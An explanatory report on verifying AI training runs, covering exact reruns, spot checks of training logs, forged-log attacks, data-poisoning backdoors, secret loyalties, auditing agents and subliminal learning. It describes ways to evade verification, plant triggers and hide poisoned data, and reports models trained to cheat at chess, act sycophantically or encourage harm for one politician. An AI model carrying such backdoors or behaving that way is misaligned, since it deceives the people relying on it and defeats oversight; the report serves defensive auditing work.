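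But deterministic kernels alone aren't enough. DeepSeek's system randomly rounds some gradients up or down before sending them between GPUs, so a verifier would need the same random numbers. Large runs also have loss spikes, in which the model suddenly gets much worse at its task. When DeepSeek's system detects one, it returns to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily changes how it assigns tokens to experts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the engineers behind the Ling models skip the affected update and mix its data back into later batches at random.

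A rerun has to repeat each of these interventions at the same step. Automatic interventions should recur if the rest of the run is deterministic, but manual ones, such as an engineer's decision to go back 500 steps, have to be recorded in the transcript.

The largest model of stated size for which Srivastava and colleagues or Chen's group reported an exact match is a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Arun and colleagues ran RepOps on models with up to 8 billion weights, but they reported how long it took and didn't compare the finished weights. Developers may have repeated much larger runs without publishing the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, nearly 14,000 times as many as that GPT-2, and its pretraining took roughly ten billion times as much computation as the GPT-2 fine-tuning. DeepSeek's claim makes an exact rerun at that scale plausible, but proving it would require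 two organizations to train such a model separately and get the same hash.

### What a full rerun costs

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. The forward pass needs about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass needs about four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so

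$$C \approx 6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}.$$

To estimate the price, we assume that each GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of the advertised 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, and costs 2 US dollars an hour to rent. The second row of the table adds the 67% slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured on the A100, and the third row is for a hypothetical run about ten times as large.

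| Run | GPU-hours | Cost (US dollars) | Time on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro pretraining | 6.7 million | 13 million | 28 days |
| The same, 67% slower | 11 million | 23 million | 47 days |
| A run of $10^{26}$ operations | 69 million | 139 million | 289 days |

These rough figures leave out post-training, hardware failures and the extra work of processing very long texts, and the cost doubles if the rental price does. But the verifier doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that helped the trainer find its recipe.

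Hatta considers it unrealistic at 2026 prices to demand that most organizations exactly reproduce a trillion-weight model. But even $139 million would be a modest expense for a large government that wants to rely on a model for military or diplomatic decisions. Getting enough suitable chips could be harder than finding the money.

A full rerun can take less time than the original. If the trainer provides 100 checkpoints, the verifier can start from all of them at once on separate groups of GPUs and check that each group arrives exactly at the next checkpoint. If the first checkpoint follows from the seed and each later one follows from the one before, the verifier has confirmed the whole run. The total computation is the same, but the checkpoints need a lot of storage. At 32 bits per weight, 100 checkpoints of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 640 terabytes, and the optimizer states would add more.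 A verifier with less money could recompute only some of the segments between checkpoints, at the risk of missing a discrepancy in the others.

### What a near match is worth

If the verifier repeats the training on different hardware and gets weights that are close to the trainer's but not identical, this is still some evidence that the trainer disclosed the real process. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU altered the final weights and outputs much less than changing the order of the data did. If the verifier used the same seed and data order but got weights far from the trainer's, it should suspect that rounding is not the only cause.

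It is hard to decide how closely a rerun must match the original. The verifier has to allow at least as much difference as hardware produces between honest runs, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide a change within that allowance. Rounding differences grow during training, so the allowance for a whole run may have to be large. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, avoid some of this growth by comparing gradients over limited stretches of training, where they found that differences between honest runs stayed small.

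Some researchers would require the retrained weights to match the originals exactly. Suliman and colleagues think this is often impractical because it can require the original hardware and software, but they allow that high-stakes cases may justify it. An audit between rival states is surely one of those cases.

If the verifier used a different seed, it can learn very little from comparing the weights and has to compare how the two models behave. Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that they behave the same way. Su and colleagues describe an attack that changed a model's answers in targeted cases while barely changing its overall benchmark results. Even if an attacker made no effort to preserve the scores, a rare backdoor would hardly ever affect them. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. If the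 trigger did appear and the model failed that prompt, the score would fall by just 0.01 percentage points.

Finding a difference also wouldn't prove that the trainer had cheated. Honestly trained models can differ on individual answers just because they were trained on different GPUs, so models trained from different seeds may well differ in some rare behaviours too.

A verifier that has rerun the full training can use its own copy of the model even if the weights don't match the trainer's. But the trainer would then have to trust that the verifier hadn't added anything of its own. If both sides need to rely on one set of weights, only an exact match avoids a dispute over whose copy to trust.

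## Can checking a sample of the training replace a full rerun?

Recomputing a random sample of a training run can catch a trainer that fabricated much of its transcript. It will probably miss a single small substitution in an otherwise honest run, and that may be enough to plant a backdoor.

Spot checks require little enough computing that a verifier can do them often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that reran every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Rounding differences also have less time to grow in a short segment, so a verifier can spot-check runs that nobody could repeat exactly from start to finish.

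### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described the basic method. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over who trained a model, and checking the work of hired computers. The trainer keeps a log with a checkpoint every so many steps, a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier then does the following:

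1. It tests whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each of these segments, it loads the starting checkpoint, checks the examples against their hashes and repeats the training.
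4. It compares its own weights $W'$ with the logged weights $W$ and accepts the segment if
$$d(W', W) \le \delta,$$
where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight updates first because updates in honest training tend to be small. A forger who joined checkpoints from unrelated runs would usually leave a large change in the weights between them.

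They tested the method on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 200 passes through the 50,000 small photos of the CIFAR-10 collection. They measured error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights and in the same data order gave an error of 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. PyTorch's deterministic settings only reduced this to 0.569. Saving a checkpoint once per pass, which developers commonly do anyway, kept the error well below 1.

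This design is meant to stop people from claiming credit for training they didn't do. Jia and colleagues count a forged log as dishonest only if producing it takes less computation than the training itself. But a state that has planted a backdoor has already done the training, and may be willing to spend as much computation again to produce a convincing false log. Choi and colleagues therefore take on the harder problem of resisting forgery by any trainer with a feasible amount of computing power.

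### What a tolerance lets through

Other researchers later produced false logs that passed these checks and took less computation than honest training. This is possible because the verifier accepts any logged weights within $\delta$ of the weights that the logged data would give, so the trainer can introduce a small error in every segment. If training neither magnifies nor shrinks these errors, they can add up to $m\delta$ over $m$ segments without any segment failing.

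According to Suliman and colleagues, these attacks required the forger to know the tolerance in advance. A verifier therefore has a reason to keep the tolerance secret, although an honest trainer could fairly object to a secret standard.

In a related attack called data forging, the trainer shows its real checkpoints but claims that different data produced them. It replaces a batch in the log with another that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, argued that a model's owner could use such a log to deny having trained on a particular item. They reported logs that passed verification for at least 98.8% of the items in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for items unlike the rest of the data. If forging worked this well in practice, a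 trainer could train on poisoned examples and show the verifier a log without them.

Suliman and colleagues found in 2024 that these attacks are much easier to detect than the earlier work suggested. The earlier researchers hadn't checked whether the errors in their forged logs were as small as those in honest ones. Suliman and colleagues trained four kinds of model, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and measured the honest error by repeatedly recomputing training steps. When they forged whole batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones in two common number formats. In bfloat16, a less precise format that developers often use for large models, they were about 100 times larger.

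The forgeries came closest to passing when only one example in a batch had to be replaced. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes about the same size as the error from an honest rerun and sometimes ten times larger. In other settings it could be nearly 100,000 times larger. The error was smaller when the model already had a low loss on the example, because the example then barely affected the weights and was easy to replace. This should help an auditor somewhat, because an example that teaches a model something new has to change the weights. It helps less if the attacker spreads the new information over many examples that each have little effect.

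Suliman and colleagues also looked for forgeries with no error. They proved that, for simple fully connected networks, two different examples can't have identical gradients. Two different batches can have identical gradients, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a matching batch made of valid images, and the researchers conjecture that finding one may be infeasible.

These checks depend on choosing the right tolerance. In one example, a verifier measures an honest error of $10^{-8}$ on its own GPU and uses that as the tolerance. An honest trainer with a different GPU might produce errors of $10^{-6}$ and fail. If the verifier makes the tolerance 100 times larger to accept that trainer's work, a forger's errors can also be 100 times larger. Exact arithmetic avoids the problem by letting the verifier set the tolerance to zero.

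### Testing what the model has just learned

Choi and colleagues define Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of what data produced a model. In their version, the trainer hands over its full training transcript. They wanted a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, and the one they found relies on models temporarily overfitting to recent data. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than it predicts similar texts it hasn't seen.

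They measure this effect for an example $d$ and weights $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of examples held out of training. If the average loss is 3.2 on the held-out texts and 3.0 on $d$, then $M$ is 0.2. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them, so it is more informative to measure how much $M$ changed during segment $i$:

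$$\Delta_M(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1}).$$

If the trainer used $d$ in segment $i$, this change should usually be large. If the trainer invented the checkpoint or used other data, there is no reason for $M$ to rise.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, $M$ for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually fell. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. It was clearer in the 1-billion-weight model than in the smaller ones, which is encouraging for audits of large models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original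 training.

The same measurements can show whether the trainer skipped some of the data it declared. The verifier finds the value of $\Delta_M$ below which, say, 10% of held-out examples fall. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below this value. If only 4% of all the declared examples do, at most about 40% of the declared examples can have been skipped. In experiments where the trainer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the method consistently distinguished these segments from honestly reported ones.

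Secretly added data is much harder to find, because the verifier can't measure $M$ for an example it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, and recompute those. This worked when they increased the data in one segment by 50%, or added 5% of a different kind of data (computer code). They acknowledge that the method wouldn't catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

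Su and colleagues found the same weakness when they adapted this test and tried to evade it. Their targeted attack, mentioned earlier, succeeded for 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, both with no check and with the memorization test in place.

### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues built OVIG for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, seeds and settings. The company trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to all of them by publishing a Merkle root, a single hash that lets it prove later that any given checkpoint was in the original set. A committee of verifiers then repeats some segments of the training, which are drawn at random only after the company has committed.

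After repeating a segment, each verifier has two sets of weights, its own and the company's. It computes a gradient from each set on the same batch and compares the two gradients number by number. Su and colleagues set limits on the allowed difference by measuring how much honest computations differ across nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD, then tripled those limits for the attack tests. They compare the whole spread of differences because a single overall distance can hide large changes in a few numbers.

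The tests covered Qwen3-4B, the image classifier ResNet-152, the language model BERT-large and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the safety margin, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With limits reused from a different dataset, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments even with the margin. It caught every attempt to skip a tenth of a batch, reuse an old gradient, compute at lower precision or alter the data.

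It also stopped the attack on Qwen3-4B in every segment the verifiers opened, even when segments were 2,000 steps long. A check based on the overall distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, stopped the attack when the verifier checked single steps, but let through 31% of attempts with 400-step segments and all of them with 2,000-step segments. The verifier's method of comparing two results therefore matters as much as the size of the difference it allows.

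Su and colleagues estimate that opening 5% of a million-step run adds a fairly modest 14.3% to its total computation. But in most of their tests they trained only a small part of each model (about 25 million weights in Qwen3-4B), and the limits could fail for very different models or hardware. OVIG is also designed to catch only deviations that visibly change the gradients.

### Small models and a second layer of checks

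Nguyen and colleagues' method, SciCheck, combines spot checks with a statistical test. The verifier trains its own model and records gradient statistics at every step. A program then checks whether the trainer's statistics resemble those of an honest run. The verifier also repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

The statistics can reveal crude tampering. Suppose the trainer flips the sign of a random share $q$ of the numbers in the gradient. Their average shrinks to $1 - 2q$ of its original size, so its square shrinks to $(1-2q)^2$, which is 64% for $q = 0.1$ and 16% for $q = 0.3$. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at 40% of the verifier's value, which caught every run with $q = 0.3$ but few with $q = 0.1$.

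When a trainer stopped early and filled the rest of its record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, the statistical detectors did little better than chance. The spot checks caught many of these runs. They also caught every run with reversed gradients or undeclared changes to the training labels, because this tampering affected every segment.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of model with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It rejected none of the honest runs for two of them and 4.4% for the third. It accepted 31% to 47% of the runs in which 10% of the training was fake, 2% to 4% of those in which 30% was fake, and none of those in which half was fake.

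SciCheck's verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier had to train a model of its own. The spot checks alone were at least as accurate as the full system and took very little time. For one model that took 24.8 seconds to train, repeating the ten segments took 0.38 seconds. When the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, training the verifier's own model adds almost no protection against these attacks.

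### The chance of catching a false segment

Suppose a share $s$ of the segments is false and the verifier checks $k$ segments at random. Each has a chance $1-s$ of being honest, so the chance that all $k$ are honest is $(1-s)^k$. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k.$$

This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier checks it. It also treats the draws as independent, although a verifier wouldn't check the same segment twice. Avoiding repeats makes the true chance of catching a false segment slightly higher, but the difference is negligible if the verifier checks only a small part of the run.

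| Share of segments that are false | Segments checked | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% |
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Sampling works well against wholesale fabrication. If a tenth of a run's segments are fake, checking 30 at random will nearly always find at least one, whether the run has 1,000 segments or 100,000. But if only one of 100,000 segments is fake, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat 95,000 segments, which is almost a full rerun.

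The chance that a verifier repeats a tampered step depends on how much of the run it repeats and how widely the trainer spread the tampering. If the verifier repeats a random share $f$ of the run and the trainer tampered with $m$ scattered steps, the chance of repeating at least one of them is about $1-(1-f)^m$. With $f = 1\%$, that is 92% for 250 scattered steps and 1% for a single step. Dividing the run into longer segments doesn't improve these odds for the same amount of compute, because each segment takes more compute to repeat.

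A verifier can't assume that an attacker has to tamper with many training steps. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they would take up less than 1% of one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches. It isn't clear, though, that they would work if the model saw them only once and all in the same batch.

The table also overstates the chance of detection when the verifier allows a tolerance. If a false segment fails the check only a fraction $r$ of the time, the chance of detection falls to $1-(1-rs)^k$. A false segment passed once in the SciCheck experiments. The trainer had done the first 35 steps of the segment and faked the other 15, and the verifier accepted it because the tolerance for that model was loose. A few poisoned documents in a huge batch might be even harder to distinguish from rounding error.

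The trainer must not know which segments the verifier will check until it has committed to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the verifier reveals a fixed number of draws during training, the trainer can safely fake everything after the last one. Two rival states could make the draw fair by each committing to a secret random number, then revealing and combining the numbers after training, so that neither could choose the result alone.

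The segments also have to form one continuous run. Otherwise, the trainer could commit to an honest run and hand over a different model. The verifier therefore checks that each segment ends with the weights the next one starts from, and that the last segment ends with the model the trainer delivered. This only requires comparing hashes, so the verifier can check the entire run with almost no computation.

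### Could anything find a single substitution?

One safeguard is to make the trainer commit to all of its data before training. Choi and colleagues go further by deriving the random seed from the data:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r_0\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins strings together, $d_1, \ldots, d_a$ are the training examples and $r_0$ is a random number that the trainer chooses. If the trainer changes one character of one example, it gets a different seed, and with it different starting weights and a different data order. This makes it very hard to find another dataset that fits the finished checkpoints. It also partly settles who should choose the seed, though the trainer can still try several values of $r_0$. If the verifier supplied $r_0$ after the trainer had committed to the data, neither side would control the result.

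Committing to the data limits the trainer's choices. The trainer can include poisoned examples in the declared dataset, where an auditor may find them, or secretly add them during training and hope that nobody repeats those steps. But the commitment doesn't make the verifier any more likely to pick the steps that used the secret examples.

Checking suspicious segments first could improve the odds of catching a false one. Suppose a verifier can check only 1,000 of 100,000 segments and has a screening test that ranks a false segment among the top 1,000 half of the time. Checking those 1,000 instead of a random 1,000 raises the chance of catching a single false segment from 1% to 50%. The memorization test and the size of the weight changes both take little enough compute to use on every segment.

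But a trainer that knows the screening test can also run it and revise its tampering until the segment looks ordinary. Choi and colleagues warn that a trainer might hide a large change in the weights by using a lower learning rate than it reported. If the verifier checks only suspicious segments, the trainer knows which ones it can safely tamper with, so the verifier should choose at least some at random.

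The verifier could also leave some of the checking until later. Jia and colleagues' scheme allows a trainer with private data to publish hashes during training and reveal the data only on request. If the trainer has to keep every checkpoint for years, the verifier can check more segments whenever it has spare computing power or the model does something odd. The trainer then can't know how much of the run the verifier will repeat. This would require a great deal of storage, and the trainer might have gained what it wanted before anybody found the substitution.

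Companies can make up for a low chance of detection with a large penalty. OVIG requires the trainer to put down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. Let $p$ be the chance of catching a cheat, $e$ the chance of wrongly failing an honest trainer, and $V$ the value of getting away with cheating. If we ignore the trainer's fee and any savings on computation, the deposit $L$ has to satisfy

$$L > \frac{(1-p)V}{p-e}.$$

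In Su and colleagues' commercial example, the deposit was about $493 when the verifiers opened 5% of the segments and $2,436 when they opened 1%. But a backdoor in a model that a rival's military uses could be worth far more than the price of training. If the backdoor were worth $1 billion, with $p = 5\%$ and $e = 0.5\%$, the deposit would have to exceed $21 billion. A government would be unlikely to agree to that, or to hand over the money after a disputed test.

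Spot checks best suit a regulator that oversees many developers and mainly wants to know whether their accounts of their training are broadly true. Two states that want to rely on one model are better off repeating all of its training with exact arithmetic. At the prices assumed earlier, a 5% sample would cut the cost of checking DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining from about $13 million to $650,000, but would leave a 95% chance of missing a single false segment.

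## Would reading the training data reveal a planted behaviour?

After an exact rerun, the verifier still has to find any poisoned examples in the disclosed data and recognize their purpose. Reading the data can expose a crudely planted behaviour and suggest what to test in the finished model. But some datasets pass on a trait that no reader would notice, because no single item shows it.

A modern training set is too large for people to read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens come to roughly 25 trillion words of English. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 1.65 billion hours, which is a year's work for more than 800,000 people.

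A large government could afford to have an AI model read the training data. Reading needs only the forward pass, so using a model with as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about a third as much as the pretraining did. The first two rows of the table use the same GPU speed and rental price as the earlier estimates. In the last two, the verifier pays a company by the token, at round prices chosen for illustration.

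| Reader | Assumed price | Cost of reading 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own model, 5 billion weights per token | $2 per GPU-hour | $0.5 million |
| Verifier's own model, 49 billion weights per token | $2 per GPU-hour | $4.5 million |
| Commercial model | $1 per million tokens | $33 million |
| Commercial model | $5 per million tokens | $165 million |

These figures exclude the reader's written output. A one-word verdict on each document would add little, but a page of reasoning about each could more than double the cost. Even so, cost is a smaller problem than the possibility that an attacker needs only a tiny amount of poisoned data.

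### Finding 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. For a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be 33 billion poisoned tokens, which would be hard to plant and hide.

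The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

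Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more examples to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean data. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

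Suppose a verifier runs a filter over that 260-billion-token set. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, it contains 260 million documents, so fewer than one in a million is poisoned. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share, $r$ the chance that the filter flags a poisoned document and $f$ the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

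The table assumes that the filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents, or about 248 of the 250. The last two rows apply the filter to a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, on the untested assumption that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to plant the behaviour.

| Documents | False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
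| 260 million | 1% | 2.6 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | 260,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 260 million | 1 in a million | 260 | 1 in 2 |
| 33 billion | 0.1% | 33 million | 1 in 130,000 |
| 33 billion | 1 in a million | 33,000 | 1 in 130 |

If one person spent five minutes on each flagged document, the 260,000 false alarms in the second row would take about 12 years of full-time work. The 33 million in the fourth row would take about 1,500 years.

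The verifier could send the flagged documents to a second reader first. If this reader had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 260,000 false alarms to 260 and keep 245 of the poisoned documents. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because two AI models may well misjudge the same odd documents.

The verifier can also look for patterns across documents. All the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment shared one trigger phrase, so a search for rare phrases that keep appearing just before nonsense would probably find them. This wouldn't work if the trigger had no fixed wording, as in Banerjee and Aarne's invented case, where the coding agent reacts to any sign of an American software environment.

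Finding one poisoned document is enough to start an investigation, so the verifier doesn't have to find them all. A random sample of 3 million of the 260 million documents would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. People could study such a sample more closely than a whole corpus, but they would still have to recognize the poison.

Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a larger share of each batch, the model needed to see more of them before the backdoor worked. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If they are right, a trainer couldn't easily plant a backdoor by secretly altering a single step, so the spot checks described earlier would be more likely to catch the tampering.

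### What the data add to an audit

Reading the data is most useful when testing the model alone has failed. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to encourage users with certain extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. They gave auditors increasing amounts of information about what to look for. Standard questioning techniques revealed nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user triggered this behaviour. Once they had the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts on the four main models.

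An AI monitor that read the training data did better without being given the name. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
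|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

These counts are very small. With one correct flag out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 6% to 79%. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 of them, but the monitor gave its top rating to only five conversations.

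The monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or about 2% of them. That many false alarms is manageable when one conversation in 32 is poisoned, but the same rate would flag more than 5 million harmless documents in the 260-million-document corpus. The experiment is encouraging for fine-tuning data, where the sets are smaller and an attacker's share may be larger, but it provides little evidence about pretraining data. The poisoned conversations were also blatant, since they showed an assistant encouraging violence or sabotage. Data that planted a loyalty through slightly better advice for one side would be much harder to spot.

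However, a complicated loyalty may require more poison than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to respond to one fixed sentence with another, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to appear in 70% of the relevant tests. Some of those conversations taught the model when to behave normally, and an attacker with better data might need fewer. Still, 60,000 conversations would give a reader much more to find than 250 documents would.

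Another option is to examine the model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger describe an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, given different kinds of access to the models, tried to discover those objectives. Such methods could recover the objectives, but direct questioning failed under realistic conditions.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much access to the training data helps an auditor detect that a customer has fine-tuned a company's model to get round its safeguards. Their auditor was an AI agent that could compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times. In every attack, each training example looked harmless on its own.

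| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
| View the training data | 23.1% |
| View the data, question the models and adapt the safety test | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The data helped mainly by showing the auditor what to try. One attack had taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a secret code. Ordinary safety tests missed it because the model still refused requests in plain English. The auditor looked at three training examples, worked out the code and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had no such clue, but training data that named the politician would have given them one.

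Auditors that could both view the data and question the models detected only 20.3% of attacks, slightly fewer than those that could only view the data. But when Egler and colleagues ran ten such audits and had another agent review them all, the rate rose to 50.7%. A government could run far more than ten. One attack, in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, was hard to detect until other models had summarized every part of the data, so a government should also make sure that the auditors cover the entire dataset.

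Egler and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects an AI auditor could add text to the dataset telling the auditor that everything is harmless. Their own attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The attack the auditor detected least often involved subliminal learning, in which the training data contained only numbers.

### Traits that no example shows

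Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the basic experiment as follows:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait. For example, they instruct it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on those lists. The student usually starts as a copy of the model that the teacher was made from.
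4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal more than it did before, although the lists never mention animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's answer. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way. Hu and colleagues report that Cloud's team found that language models couldn't identify the animal by inspecting the data.

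Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. According to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For some input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output on $x$ then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

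$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs on $x$ differ. The argument doesn't require $x$ to concern the trait, so the input could be a list of numbers or a cake recipe. But both models have to start from the same weights. Otherwise $J$ is different for each, and a change that makes the teacher favour cats may have a different effect in the student. The theorem also covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a full training run will pass on a particular trait.

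Experiments mostly support the requirement for related models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then fine-tuned other models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A model that started from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters, while one fine-tuned on answers from an ordinary copy of Qwen didn't improve. A model from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as before.

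Data can sometimes plant a behaviour even if it wasn't written by a close relative of the model, so an auditor needs to examine that data carefully too. One method doesn't require any model-written poison. Hu and colleagues used a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues to choose 25,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, from a public collection of 740,000 pairs. The chosen pairs looked unrelated to the intended trait, yet training on them made five models from several families more sycophantic, and training on a different subset made them more misaligned. Every pair in such a dataset would be genuine, so an auditor would have to ask why the trainer had left out the rest.

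### Backdoors without a visible trigger

*Beyond Owls* tests a behaviour that is closer to a secret loyalty than a preference for cats is, by checking whether a student can inherit a behaviour along with its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. They then trained students on the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and to none of the prompts with men's names or no names. The students also answered in French to 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teachers had never seen in training.

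In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. In the main French experiment and the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. When a student saw only the text, the researchers needed 50 times as many number sequences, and French answers reached 17.0% at one point but fell to 8.5% by the end. In a third task, predicting the output of a small random neural network, a student that saw the probabilities learned part of the skill, while one that saw only the text learned just the answer format.

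If a trainer used the teacher's probabilities, the disclosed data must include them, and an auditor can see that they came from another model. With ordinary text, the auditor may not be able to tell who wrote it and would need records of which models wrote the data.

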